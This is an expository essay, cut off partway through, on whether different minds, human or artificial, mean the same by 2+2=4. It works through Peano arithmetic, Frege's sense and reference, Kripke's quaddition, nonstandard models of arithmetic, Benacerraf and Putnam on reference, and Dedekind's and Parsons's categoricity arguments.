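# Whether 2+2=4 Means the Same to Different Minds, Human and Artificial

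## What it takes to mean the same thing by 2+2=4

The equation 2+2=4 is a truth of elementary arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Children learn it early, and pocket calculators and language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) reproduce it without trouble. But two people can agree that a sentence is true and still understand it differently, for example when one of its words has two meanings and the sentence is true on both. Philosophers and logicians have asked whether this could happen with arithmetic, and what, if anything, rules it out between two people or between a person and a machine.

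### A proof in three steps

Formal arithmetic starts from two signs: 0 for zero, and S for "the successor of", that is, the next number after. Every numeral (a sign for a number) then abbreviates a string of these. 1 is S0, 2 is SS0, 3 is SSS0 and 4 is SSSS0. Two equations govern addition, for all numbers x and y:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The first means that adding zero to a number doesn't change it, and the second means that adding the number after y to x gives the number after x+y. Both belong to Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms and rules that Arbital's *Peano Arithmetic* traces to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano in 1889. In this notation, 2+2=4 is written SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0, and the proof is as follows.

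1. SS0 + 0 = SS0. This is the first equation, with SS0 for x.
2. SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0) = SSS0. This is the second equation, with 0 for y, followed by line 1.
3. SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SSSS0. This is the second equation again, with S0 for y, followed by line 2.

Trinity College Dublin's *A formal proof* spells out the same argument in ten lines, because a strict system requires a separate line for each axiom, each step from "all x" to a particular numeral, and each link in a chain of equalities. The method works for other numbers too. In *Exercises*, Smith asks readers to tighten the proof that a very weak theory, which he calls Baby Arithmetic, proves the correct sum of any two numerals.

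Leibniz gave an older proof, which Nutting (2013) examines at length in *Understanding Arithmetic through Definitions*. Leibniz defined 2 as 1 and 1, 3 as 2 and 1, and 4 as 3 and 1, and then reasoned that 2+2 = 2+1+1 = 3+1 = 4. The German logician Gottlob Frege noticed that the step from 2+(1+1) to (2+1)+1 requires the associativity of addition, the law that the placing of brackets makes no difference to a sum, and that Leibniz had not stated this law. The modern proof does not have this gap because its second equation, with "+1" written in place of S, is x+(y+1) = (x+y)+1, which is exactly the piece of associativity that Leibniz needed.

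### Formula and interpretation

The proof never specifies what 0, S and + stand for. Trinity College Dublin's *A formal system for arithmetic* defines a formal system as a language, a set of axioms and a set of rules of inference, none of which is a meaning. An interpretation supplies meaning by assigning objects and operations to the signs, which makes the formulas true or false. Arbital's presentation introduces the symbols first, without meanings, and only then adds that we want to read O (its sign for zero) as the number 0 and S as the successor operation.

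The same formula can be read in different ways. If the numerals name the usual numbers but "+" stands for multiplication, 2+2=4 is still true, since twice two is four, although the first equation fails (x times 0 is 0, not x). If "+" stands for subtraction, the formula is false. The numerals can also name different objects. If there is only one object, which is its own successor and gives itself when added to itself, then every numeral names that object, both equations hold, and 2+2=4 and 2+2=5 are both true. The truth of 2+2=4 therefore puts almost no limit on what a person who asserts it may be talking about.

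Frege disliked this way of speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* quotes his complaint that a thought, when properly expressed, "leaves no room for different interpretations". He was answering the mathematician David Hilbert, who reinterpreted the signs in axioms to prove things about the axioms. The encyclopedia illustrates their disagreement with the inference from "x had a nightmare" to "x had a dream". If only the form counts, the inference is invalid, because one could assign other meanings to the two predicates. For Frege it is valid, because a nightmare is a bad dream. But his complaint is about thoughts, and speakers exchange marks and sounds, so it leaves open which thought each speaker attaches to them.

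### Sense and reference

Frege also supplied the standard vocabulary for that question. The reference of an expression is the thing it stands for, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. In *Translations from the Writings of Gottlob Frege*, Frege takes the number 4 to be the reference of "2+2", just as London is the reference of "the capital of England". The numeral "4" has the same reference, which is why 2+2=4 is true. Both 2+2=4 and 4=4 identify one number with itself, but only 2+2=4 is worth teaching to a child, because "2+2" and "4" have different senses.

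By Frege's test, two expressions for the same thing differ in sense if someone could accept a sentence containing one and reject the same sentence with the other swapped in. Someone who does not know that the Morning Star is the Evening Star may think a claim is true of one and false of the other. Likewise, for Frege, "2⁴" and "4²" both refer to the number 16 but differ in sense.

We need the distinction between sense and reference for the plus sign as much as for the numerals. One could take "+" to stand for an endless list of triples, (2, 2, 4), (2, 3, 5) and so on, where the third number is the sum of the other two. Nutting objects that Leibniz's proof would then have no purpose, because (2, 2, 4) would be on the list by definition. Nor could a finite mind survey the list to check that moving brackets never changes a sum. A defender of the list can reply that the triples are only the reference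 of "+", and that the proof has its purpose at the level of sense. Either way, people who add must have some way of thinking of addition other than going through the list.

### Four grades of sameness

"They mean the same by 2+2=4" can therefore make a weak claim or a strong one. Four grades are worth keeping apart.

1. The same verdict: the formula is true as each of the two understands it.
2. The same number structure: the numbers of one match the numbers of the other one to one, zero with zero and successor with successor. Logicians call such structures isomorphic.
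3. The same function for "+": under that matching, the plus sign gives corresponding results for every pair of numbers.
4. The same concept: the two also think of numbers and addition in the same way, which shows in the inferences they draw and in what they apply the words to.

The second grade requires matching numbers rather than identical ones because of two well-known definitions from set theory. Ernst Zermelo defined each number as the set whose only member is the number before it, so 2 is {1}. John von Neumann defined each number as the set of all the numbers before it, so 2 is {0, 1}. These are different objects, yet Nutting has no doubt that the two men were doing the same arithmetic. She argues that both began from numbers people already knew, like two biologists with rival accounts of the same animal's internal anatomy.

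She is more hesitant to say that people mean the same thing when they arrive at different objects by wholly separate routes, since the similarity of their results might then seem a coincidence. Her best case for sameness even there compares someone who thinks of numbers as positions (first, second, third) with someone who thinks of them as sizes of collections. The positions can be naturally matched to the sizes, so at worst each truth about one has a counterpart truth about the other, which is enough for the second grade.

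Two speakers, Ruth and Omar, both assert 2+2=4. Ruth uses the numerals for the ordinary numbers and "+" for addition. Omar may or may not understand the symbols the same way.

Suppose first that Omar's numbers are the hours on a clock face, from 0 to 11, and that the successor of 11 is 0. He and Ruth still agree that 2+2=4. He can even use her proof, line for line, because both addition equations hold on a clock. But his number structure differs from hers because it runs in a circle, so his 7+8 is 3. Excluding him requires an assumption that the proof doesn't use, such as the first axiom in nLab's *Robinson arithmetic*, by which 0 is not the successor of anything. Even the full list of Peano's axioms, in its usual logical form, doesn't single out Ruth's numbers, because it also has nonstandard models, with extra elements after all the ordinary numbers.

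Omar might instead mean the ordinary numbers by "2" and "4" but something different by "+". If he means multiplication, he and Ruth still agree that 2+2=4, but they disagree about 1+1. He could also mean quaddition, the philosopher Saul Kripke's invented function, which equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and is otherwise 5. Then he and Ruth disagree only when at least one of the numbers is 57 or more.

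Over the ordinary numbers, the two equations determine every sum, since the first gives x+0 and the second then gives x+1, x+2 and so on. So if Omar means quaddition, he must break one of them somewhere. He breaks the second at 2+57, which for him is 5, although his 2+56 is 58 and the next number is 59. To rely on the equations, Ruth would therefore need to know that Omar accepts them for all numbers, and that he means the same thing by "all numbers" as she does.

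Whether two minds use the same function also depends on which numbers are being added. Frege pointed out that every widening of the field of numbers requires a new definition of the plus sign. Strictly, an engineer who adds complex numbers uses a function that covers more numbers than that of a child who adds apples. The fair comparison is over the natural numbers, where the two functions coincide.

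Suppose finally that Omar's "+" and Ruth's agree everywhere. Ruth adds by the two equations above and works through the second number, so for 2+5 she starts at 2 and takes five steps. Omar has learned a different pair, 0+y = y and S(x)+y = S(x+y), and works through the first number, so he starts at 5 and takes two steps. That their results always agree needs proof, and proving it amounts to proving that the order of adding makes no difference. Douglas Hofstadter's formal proof of this takes 56 lines, according to Trinity College Dublin. A person could understand both procedures and still wonder whether they always agree. By Frege's test that makes two senses, and on a strict view two concepts of one function.

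It is much less clear whether the strict view is right. If every difference in procedure makes a new concept, hardly any two people share one, and a person who only sometimes starts from the larger number when adding has more than one. But if no such difference counts, the fourth grade is no different from the third. Nutting takes it as beyond doubt that ancient mathematicians made the same basic arithmetical claims as people do today. Those mathematicians had no successor equations, so anyone who agrees with her needs a standard loose enough to include them.

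Samuels and Snyder (2023), in *Number Concepts*, defend the view that an adult has several related concepts for each number word. They contrast counting two toys on a table, calling two an even number, and naming somebody contestant number two. They present this as a new position, not settled science. If they are right, we should ask which of several concepts of two Ruth and Omar share, rather than whether they share "the" concept.

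### Determinacy and evidence

Suppose Ruth wonders which function Omar means. She may be asking whether his meaning is determinate, that is, whether facts about him, his community or the world settle that he means addition and not some rival function, even if nobody can discover those facts. Or she may be asking how she could find out which function he means.

Kripke's discussion of the rival function concerns determinacy, or whether any fact settles what a speaker means. A sceptic challenges a speaker to show that he meant addition by "plus" all along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about his own mind and behaviour. If the speaker still cannot produce a fact that picks out addition, the sceptic concludes that there is none. Someone with ordinary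 doubts about other minds instead assumes that Omar means something definite and fears only that we cannot know what it is. Most commentators follow the philosopher Paul Boghossian in making this distinction, though the encyclopedia notes that Hannah Ginsborg dissents.

An answer to the sceptic must cite a fact that meets what the encyclopedia calls the extensionality condition. The fact must determine the right answer to every sum, such as 4 for 2+2 and 125 for 68+57, even when the numbers are so large that nobody will ever add them.

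Ruth cannot assess evidence of what Omar means without assuming something about what, if anything, makes his meaning determinate, because evidence is always evidence for some fact. Suppose she gives him a thousand sums and he gets them all right. How strongly this supports the claim that he means addition depends on what meaning addition consists in. If it is a disposition to answer with the sum, his answers are a sample of what she is testing for. If it consists in how his brain works, his answers are effects of that working, and a different working might have had the same effects. If it consists in membership of a community that uses "+" in a certain way, his score matters less than whom he learned the sign from. And if nothing makes his meaning determinate, another thousand sums will not help her, because there is no fact about what he means for them to be evidence of.

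Ruth does not need a finished theory of what it is to mean addition before she starts checking whether Omar means it. People told gold from brass long before chemistry, but they relied on the metals being different and on colour and weight being related to that difference. Ruth could also know exactly what meaning addition consists in and have no way of checking whether Omar satisfies it.

Even his mistakes raise the issue. If he answers 5 to 2+2 after a sleepless night, she will blame tiredness and still believe that he means addition. That is surely sensible, but it assumes that what a person means can differ from what he says on a given occasion, and she needs to explain what makes it true that he still means addition when his answer is wrong.

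## What the axioms of arithmetic settle and what they leave open

Ruth can begin by asking Omar which axioms he accepts. Each one rules out any interpretation of his words that makes it false. *Logical Pinpointing* describes a common impression that theorems such as 2+2=4 were true of the numbers all along, and that people made up the Peano axioms only to be able to talk about the numbers. If that is what the axioms are for, Ruth can judge them by which interpretations remain once Omar has accepted them all.

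### One axiom at a time

Someone who accepts only the two addition equations may still be talking about a single object that is its own successor, or about the hours on a clock.

The axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number excludes both readings, but it doesn't exclude a sequence that loops back later. Omar's numbers could run from 0 to 11, with 5 as the successor of 11. Nothing comes before 0, and he can add by taking steps along the sequence, so both equations hold and his 2+2 is 4. But 4 and 11 have the same successor, 5. A further axiom, that numbers with the same successor are the same number, excludes this reading too.

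Given these two axioms, different numerals always name different objects. If "4" and "9" named the same object, then SSSS0 = SSSSSSSSS0, and Ruth could remove an S from each side four times to reach 0 = SSSSS0. That would make 0 a successor, which the axioms rule out. So Omar's numbers include a faithful copy of hers, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and can differ from hers only by including something more.

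A mailing-list post by Boucher (2007) gives a simple example, which adds one point, c, to the ordinary numbers. The point c is its own successor, and any sum involving c is c. It isn't 0 or the successor of any ordinary number, and the addition equations hold for it. If c times 0 is 0 and c times anything else is c, this interpretation satisfies all seven axioms that nLab lists for Robinson arithmetic, a theory with rules for successor, addition and multiplication but without induction.

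With two extra points, a and b, even the order of addition can matter. Let each be its own successor, and let 0+a be b. The axioms so far allow this, because the second addition equation requires only that 0+S(a) equal S(0+a), and both are b. But a+0 is a by the first equation, so it differs from 0+a. The lecture notes *Robinson's Arithmetic* point out that even the commutative laws of addition and multiplication do not follow from axioms of this kind.

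2+2=4 is true in all these interpretations, because its proof needs only the two addition equations. Ruth therefore can't rule out any of the interpretations from the fact that Omar agrees that 2+2=4.

### What induction adds

The remaining axioms concern mathematical induction. If 0 has a property, and if S(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Peano arithmetic in its usual form belongs to first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over individual numbers and not over properties or sets of them. One therefore can't write "for every property" in a single axiom. Instead there is one axiom for each formula φ(x) of the language:

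If φ(0), and if φ(x) implies φ(S(x)) for all x, then φ(x) for all x.

Applying induction to the formula "S(x) is not x" rules out c. The formula holds for 0, because 0 is not a successor. If it holds for x, it holds for S(x), because otherwise x and S(x) would be different numbers with the same successor. By induction, no number is its own successor. Applying induction to the formula 0+x = x likewise rules out the pair a and b.

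Induction in Peano arithmetic applies only to properties that a formula in its language can express. Artemov (2026) stresses in *Provability of Consistency* that no such formula picks out the ordinary numbers, which are those that can be reached from 0 in finitely many steps. This property holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, but without a formula for it, we cannot use induction to conclude that everything has it and so exclude all other extra elements.

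Barnes and Monro (1974), in *A simple model for a weak system of arithmetic*, studied induction in a language with only 0 and the successor function S. There, the infinitely many induction axioms add only two facts, that 0 is the only number without a predecessor and that no chain of successors returns to its start. The ordinary numbers plus a separate copy of the integers satisfy all these axioms. Including addition and multiplication allows more formulas, and so more induction axioms, which exclude this model but not every model with extra elements.

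### Building a nonstandard model

The standard proof of this uses the compactness theorem for first-order logic. By this theorem, a list of sentences has a model if every finite selection from it has one. This holds because any list without a model allows a proof of a contradiction. That proof has finitely many lines, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences together have no model.

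MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* applies the theorem to a list far stronger than the Peano axioms.

1. Take every sentence of the language that is true of the ordinary numbers, including those that nobody will ever prove.
2. Add a new name, c, and the sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2", and so on, one for each numeral.
3. Pick any finite selection from the enlarged list. It contains only finitely many sentences about c, and if the largest numeral in them is 1,000, the ordinary numbers make the whole selection true once c names 1,001.
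4. By compactness, some single interpretation makes the entire list true.
5. In that interpretation c is greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. No ordinary number is like that, so the interpretation is not isomorphic to the ordinary numbers.

This c is different from the c in the earlier example, which was its own successor. It has a successor c+1, a predecessor c−1 and a double, and it is either even or odd, because these things are true of all numbers.

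The same truths determine how the extra elements are arranged. They all come after the ordinary numbers, since anything less than 3, say, is 0, 1 or 2. Each extra element belongs to a chain of successors and predecessors that is ordered like the integers. If c is an extra element, twice c is larger than c+1, c+2 and everything else in c's chain, so there is always a later chain. Half of c, rounded up if c is odd, lies in an earlier chain, and the midpoint between elements of two chains lies in a chain between them. *Nonstandard free groups* (2026) fully describes the order for countable models, those whose elements can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on. Each consists of the natural numbers followed by copies of the integers, with the copies ordered like the rational numbers.

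All the countable nonstandard models share this order, but they differ in their addition and multiplication. According to *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013), there are as many of these models, up to isomorphism, as real numbers.

The Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem discovered such models in the early 1930s, by a different construction. He announced in the title of his 1934 paper that no countable list of statements about numbers can characterise the number sequence. According to Gaifman's *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective*, Skolem took his theorem to show a shortcoming of formal axioms and did not conclude that the ordinary numbers were doubtful. The theorem itself mentions those numbers, and asserts that there is a second system that differs from them in structure but agrees with them on every sentence. Skolem had been much more willing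 to doubt uncountable sets when he found countable models of set theory.

### Which statements keep their truth value

*Robinson's Arithmetic* proves that the axioms without induction already decide every equation between numerals. Repeated use of the addition and multiplication rules proves the true ones, such as 2+2=4. The axioms also refute 2+2=5, because they prove that 2+2 is 4, and removing four S's from each side of 4=5 gives 0=S0, which they forbid. Every equation between numerals therefore has the same truth value in all models of the axioms, including nonstandard models with extra elements, as it does in the ordinary numbers.

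All models also agree on true claims that some number passes a finite check. For example, every model has a prime greater than 1,000, because every model contains 1,009 and gives the same results when one tests its divisors. True claims about all ordinary numbers may fail in some models, because a counterexample may lie among the extra elements. In the earlier example with the extra elements a and b, the law 0+x = x fails at a, even though the axioms without induction prove it for each ordinary number.

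With the full Peano axioms, an example is harder to find. The logician Kurt Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that a statement about proofs becomes a statement about numbers. One such statement, the consistency statement, is that no number codes a proof of 0=1 from the Peano axioms. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* summarises Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as the result that no sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency. By this theorem, if the Peano axioms are consistent, the consistency statement does not follow from them, so there is a model of the axioms in which it is false. In that model, some element counts as the code of a proof of 0=1, but it comes after all the ordinary numbers and corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down.

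Artemov argues from this that the formal statement of consistency is stronger than consistency itself. Hilbert's notion of consistency concerns real, finite proofs, whose codes are ordinary numbers, but "for all x" in the formal statement also covers the extra elements of nonstandard models. Artemov therefore argues that a proof formalisable in Peano arithmetic can establish consistency in Hilbert's sense. Most logicians take Gödel's theorem to rule out such a proof, and the two sides disagree about what should count as formalising one. Who is right matters less for Ruth's purposes, because both sides accept the model in which the consistency statement is false.

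Goodstein's theorem is an example that isn't about proofs. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The next number comes from replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the one after that from replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2+1, the results are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², they are 26, 41, 60, 83 and so on, and the number of steps needed to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. The English mathematician Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that this general statement does not follow from the Peano axioms, although each instance does. So in some models there is a starting number, necessarily an extra one, whose sequence never reaches 0.

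Ruth can't confirm that Omar's numbers are the same as hers by asking which statements of arithmetic he accepts. If he rejects Goodstein's theorem, he may be talking about a nonstandard model. But even if he accepts it and every other truth of arithmetic, his numbers could still differ from hers, because all those truths also hold in the model built by compactness. So 2+2=4 is true on any reading of the axioms, but the axioms don't settle which numbers it is about.

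### Why this is worse for numbers than for dogs

MIT OpenCourseWare explains the worry by comparing numbers with a dog called Fido. People have scratched Fido behind the ears, and this contact helps explain how his name came to refer to him. Nobody has that kind of contact with numbers. We use them to count everyday things, but only the ones near the beginning of the sequence, where all the models agree. Only the theory itself seems to be left to settle what number words refer to, and it has nonstandard models. Adding everything we believe about sets and real numbers doesn't help, because compactness applies to the larger theory too.

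Gaifman thinks that nonstandard models don't support doubts about the ordinary numbers, and the construction above shows why. It used one sentence for each ordinary number and relied on the difference between finite and infinite selections. Somebody who didn't understand the ordinary numbers could not follow it, let alone recognise the result as nonstandard.

This is a good reply to a philosopher who concludes that nobody can mean the ordinary numbers, but it helps Ruth much less. She can be confident that she means the ordinary numbers, construct the nonstandard model in her own terms, and then ask what shows that Omar isn't talking about that model. His axioms don't show this, because he would accept the same ones either way.

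### Two boys and the number 17

Even if Omar's numbers had the right structure, the question of which objects they are would remain. The American philosopher Paul Benacerraf made this problem famous in *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965) with a story about two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn to count. To teach them arithmetic, their fathers tell them which of the sets they already know are the ones other people call numbers. Ernie learns von Neumann's definition of the numbers, and Johnny learns Zermelo's.

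Both boys can prove the Peano axioms, define addition and multiplication, and count marbles, but they disagree about whether 3 belongs to 17. Ernie thinks every smaller number belongs to 17, so 17 has seventeen members. Johnny thinks only 16 does, so 17 has one member. When they ask ordinary people, who have used numbers all their lives, the people have no answer.

Benacerraf argues from this that numbers are not sets. The two accounts can't both be right, because 3 would then be two different sets. If exactly one were right, there should be a reason to prefer it, but they differ only in ways unconnected with how anyone uses number words. He also objects to Frege's proposal to identify 3 with the class of all three-membered classes, which may seem less arbitrary, on the grounds that no consistent theory has room for such a class alongside the usual principles about sets. The reduction of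 arithmetic to set theory doesn't show that numbers are sets either. The logician Gaisi Takeuti had reduced a standard set theory to a theory of ordinal numbers, which would be an equally good reason to say that sets are really numbers.

The premise most open to attack is that a correct account must have reasons in its favour. A realist could hold that 3 is one particular set and that we will never know which. That may be a tenable view of what numbers are, but it is a poor account of what Ernie means by "3". Something about Ernie or his teachers would have to connect his word with that set rather than Johnny's, and nothing in their use of the word does.

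### Exchanging the objects

Another American philosopher, Hilary Putnam, raised the corresponding problem about reference without relying on sets. *Structure and Categoricity* (Button and Walsh, 2015) traces his argument to an elementary construction. If we exchange the objects of any interpretation in any one-to-one way and adjust the meaning of every sign to fit, the result is isomorphic to the original, so exactly the same sentences are true in both.

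Suppose Omar's "2" names the number 7 and his "7" names the number 2, while his other numerals name the usual numbers. Suppose also that his "+" stands for an operation that swaps 2 and 7 wherever they occur among the numbers to be added, adds as usual, and then makes the same swap in the result. When he asserts 2+2=4, he is applying this operation to 7 and 7. The first swap gives 2 and 2, their ordinary sum is 4, and the second swap leaves 4 unchanged, so he is right. When he asserts 5+2=7, he is applying it to 5 and 7. The first swap gives 5 and 2, their ordinary sum is 7, and the second swap turns 7 into 2, which is the number his "7" names, so he is right again. He will be right whenever Ruth is, because the change in what his numerals name and the change in what his "+" stands for always cancel.

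One could object that this reading is obviously perverse. Putnam answered that any explanation of why some readings are better than others is itself a piece of theory, and one can reinterpret its words in the same way. In one of his examples, which Button and Walsh discuss, the exchange makes "cat" refer to cherries. Critics reply that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat", and that if causation does fix reference, reinterpreting the word "causation" only gets its meaning wrong.

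Following the philosopher Timothy Bays, Maia (2019) sets out the general form of Putnam's arguments in *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic*: our theory and observations do not fix a single intended interpretation, and nothing else could fix one, so there isn't one. The reply about cats disputes the claim that nothing else could, but it isn't available for numbers, at least not in the same form, because the number 2 doesn't cause anyone to say "two". The argument is therefore much more troubling for arithmetic than for talk about animals.

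### Does only structure matter?

Benacerraf argued that it doesn't matter which objects the numbers are. On his view, to be the number 3 is just to come after 2 and the numbers before it, and to be followed by 4, 5 and so on. Any object could fill this position in some sequence, and arithmetic describes what all such sequences have in common. Philosophers call such views structuralism. By this standard, Ernie and Johnny never disagreed about arithmetic, and neither do Ruth and Omar if Omar has exchanged 2 and 7, because in each case one person's numbers can be matched with the other's so that the operations correspond.

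That verdict seems right in both cases. The difference could never affect a calculation, proof or count, and it would be odd to tell Ernie that he had misunderstood 2+2=4 because he thinks 3 is a member of 17. Structuralism does not settle whether two people think of the numbers in the same way, which is a further question about their concepts.

Some structuralists still hold that a numeral names a definite object. The American philosopher Stewart Shapiro argues that the natural number structure exists in its own right and that "27" refers to the 27-place in it. Button and Walsh point out that the places are abstract objects too, and that the same exchange construction yields an interpretation in which "27" refers to any object we choose. If Shapiro answers that the places are the preferred candidates, he needs to explain why our words refer to them rather than to other abstract objects,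 which is Putnam's problem again. Benacerraf's version of structuralism avoids this by giving up the claim that each number word has a single referent.

Neither version helps with nonstandard models. These differ in structure from the ordinary numbers, so if Omar is talking about one, a structuralist has to say that he means something different from Ruth, even if they agree about every sentence. Structuralism also doesn't explain what would make Omar's axioms describe one structure rather than the other. Button and Walsh observe that Putnam's challenge applies again here, to whole theories instead of single numerals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dedekind’s Contributions to the Foundations of Mathematics* credits the German mathematician Richard Dedekind with formulating the axioms and proving them categorical. He could single out the structure only because he allowed induction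 for every set of numbers, not just those that a formula defines. Others have appealed to Tennenbaum's theorem, which shows that no program could compute addition in a countable nonstandard model.

Benacerraf also suggests, more modestly, that there are no numbers beyond the number words, and that we use the sequence of words as a yardstick when we count. Even then, Ruth may not be able to show Omar what she means by pointing to the numerals themselves, 0, S0, SS0 and so on. He can inspect as many as she writes down, but she also means the ones she will never write, every string with a finite number of S's in front of the 0. If Omar's numbers are nonstandard, he may take "a finite number" to include some of the extra ones, and no list of first-order axioms can rule out that reading.

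## Whether a stronger logic singles out the natural numbers

First-order induction fails to exclude nonstandard models because it covers only those properties that a formula of arithmetic can express. Second-order logic removes the restriction. Besides "for every number x" it allows "for every property X", so a single axiom can replace the infinitely many induction axioms:

For every property X, if 0 has X, and if S(x) has X whenever x does, then every number has X.

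A property here is any set of numbers, whether or not anyone can describe it. In a nonstandard model, the ordinary numbers form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members but leaves out the extra elements. The new axiom rules out such a set, so Omar's numbers can't be nonstandard if the axiom is true of them.

### Dedekind's theorem

Dedekind reasoned about sets of numbers in this way in 1888. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (Maddy and Väänänen, 2022) quotes a letter in which he asks how to rid a number system of the extra elements, which he calls "alien intruders". Keeping only what can be reached from 0 in a finite number of steps would have been circular, because "a finite number of steps" already relies on the numbers he was trying to define. Instead he defined a chain as a set that contains the successor of each of its members, and took the numbers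 to be the things that belong to every chain containing 0. This excludes all intruders without using the word "finite", because the ordinary numbers form such a chain and no intruder belongs to it.

He then proved that any two interpretations of the second-order axioms are isomorphic. For Ruth's numbers and Omar's, the proof goes roughly like this.

1. Make Ruth's 0 and Omar's 0 partners. Whenever two numbers are partners, make their successors partners too, and pair nothing else.
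2. Consider the set of Ruth's numbers that have exactly one partner. It contains her 0, and it contains the successor of each of its members, because 0 is not a successor and no two numbers share a successor. By her induction axiom, it contains all her numbers.
3. Consider the set of Omar's numbers that have exactly one partner. For the same reasons it contains his 0 and the successor of each of its members. By his induction axiom, it contains all his numbers.
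4. The pairing therefore matches the two sequences one to one, with zero opposite zero and successor opposite successor. Since both people's addition obeys the same two equations, their sums correspond as well.

If Omar's numbers included an extra element c, c would have no partner. The set of numbers with partners would then contain his 0 and the successor of each of its members, but it would not contain c, so his induction axiom would be false.

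The theorem also implies that every sentence of arithmetic is either true in all interpretations of the axioms or false in all of them, because the same sentences are true in isomorphic interpretations. This includes sentences that nobody can prove or refute.

Dedekind's aim was more modest than Ruth's. According to Maddy and Väänänen, he had no doubt that the numbers were determinate, and wanted to show that one could characterise them without appealing to intuitions of space or time. They judge that he succeeded. His assumptions about which sets exist were too generous, and by 1903 he was worried about them, but later work has shown that principles weaker than Peano arithmetic are enough for the proof. There is still a problem with using his theorem to find out what Omar means, but these assumptions are not the cause.

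### What "every property" covers

Step 3 applies Omar's induction axiom to the set of his numbers that have exactly one partner. This is legitimate only if he means "every property" to cover that set.

The American logician Leon Henkin studied interpretations in which "every property" covers only some sets of numbers. Such an interpretation must include a set for every formula of the language, a requirement called comprehension, but it need not include any others. Logicians call an interpretation full if it includes every set of its numbers, and Dedekind's theorem applies only to full interpretations.

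Suppose Omar's numbers include extra elements, and his properties include everything he can define, such as being even, being prime or being less than c, but not the property of being an ordinary number. The second-order induction axiom is then true as he understands it, because the one kind of set that would refute it is missing. Dedekind's proof fails at step 3 for the same reason. Such interpretations exist. On Henkin's approach, second-order logic behaves like a first-order theory of numbers and sets of numbers, so the compactness theorem again yields a model with extra elements.

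Ruth could not detect the difference from Omar's reasoning. Picollo and Waxman (2023), in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, point out that the usual proof rules for second-order logic yield exactly the consequences that hold in all Henkin interpretations. Gödel's work implies that no mechanically checkable rules would yield everything that holds in all full interpretations. Omar can therefore accept every step of every proof Ruth gives him, including her proof of Dedekind's theorem, and still have nonstandard numbers.

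She might explain that by "every property" she means absolutely every set of numbers. But Omar could also interpret her set theory in a way she doesn't intend. Picollo and Waxman, following the American philosopher Charles Parsons, note that two interpretations of set theory can each contain a model of arithmetic that is full by that interpretation's standards, even though the two models are not isomorphic.

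### Just more theory

Putnam made this into a general argument. He started from the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, by which a first-order theory with a countable vocabulary and at least one infinite model has models of every infinite size. Models of different sizes can't be isomorphic, so no such theory singles out one structure. When someone proposes second-order logic as a solution, Putnam replies that our use of its symbols doesn't settle that they have their full reading. In a passage that Button and Walsh quote, he says that one would have to credit the mind with "special powers" of grasping second-order notions. Anything Ruth adds to explain the full reading is just more theory, and it can be reinterpreted too.

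The reply about cats and cherries doesn't help much here, because no causal link connects the phrase "every property" to its full interpretation. Button and Walsh point out that the distinction between full and Henkin interpretations is itself abstract and mathematical, and that Dedekind's theorem was supposed to explain how we grasp abstract mathematical ideas.

Other additions to first-order logic also make arithmetic categorical. One could add the expression "there are only finitely many" and require every number to have only finitely many predecessors. Or one could add "there are exactly as many of these as of those" and require that no two numbers have equally many predecessors. An extra element c would violate this requirement, because c and c+1 both have infinitely many predecessors, and adding one thing to an infinite collection doesn't make it larger. One could also allow infinitely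 long sentences and use one to state that everything is 0, or S0, or SS0, and so on. Button and Walsh raise the same objection to all three. Omar would have to understand "finitely many", "exactly as many" or "and so on" as Ruth does, and it is hard to see how he could without already having her idea of the numbers.

Putnam's sceptic may not be able to stop at first-order logic. First-order formulas and proofs have finite length, so someone who doubts that "finite" has a definite meaning is not entitled to the theorems about first-order logic on which the doubt depends. But Ruth cannot use this argument, or Gaifman's reply about nonstandard models, to learn what Omar means.

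Shapiro argues in the opposite direction. In his view, mathematicians plainly talk about one natural number structure, and first-order logic can't account for this, so the best explanation is that they have access to something stronger. The argument may persuade people who already accept that the structure is unique. Others can reverse the reasoning and conclude that "every property" is as indeterminate as the numbers are, and Dedekind's theorem is compatible with either conclusion.

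### Two speakers compare numbers

Parsons tried to do without second-order logic. Following the British philosopher Michael Dummett, he treated the problem as one of communication and asked how one speaker could come to know that another's numbers have the same structure as his own. He also thought that the idea of number is more elementary than the idea of set, so the answer should not require either speaker to know set theory.

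Instead of the second-order axiom, Parsons used a rule now called open-ended induction. It lets a speaker apply induction to any well-defined predicate, including ones added to the language later. The philosophers Vann McGee and Shaughan Lavine rely on the same idea. Someone who accepts the rule, such as Ruth, commits only to reasoning by induction with each new predicate as she comes to understand it. She doesn't have to survey all properties of numbers or say what they are.

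The argument then goes as follows.

1. Ruth and Omar talk until each can use the other's words for number, zero and successor. To keep the two vocabularies apart, they speak of Ruth-numbers and Omar-numbers.
2. Each lets the other's words into induction.
3. Ruth defines a translation, t, by recursion. It takes her 0 to Omar's 0, and if it takes x to y, it takes the successor of x to Omar's successor of y. Her 2 therefore goes to the successor of the successor of his 0, which is his 2.
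4. By induction on Ruth-numbers, she proves that t never takes two of her numbers to the same Omar-number. Only her 0 can go to his 0, because his 0 is not a successor. And if x shares its translation with no other number, neither does the successor of x, because different Omar-numbers have different successors.
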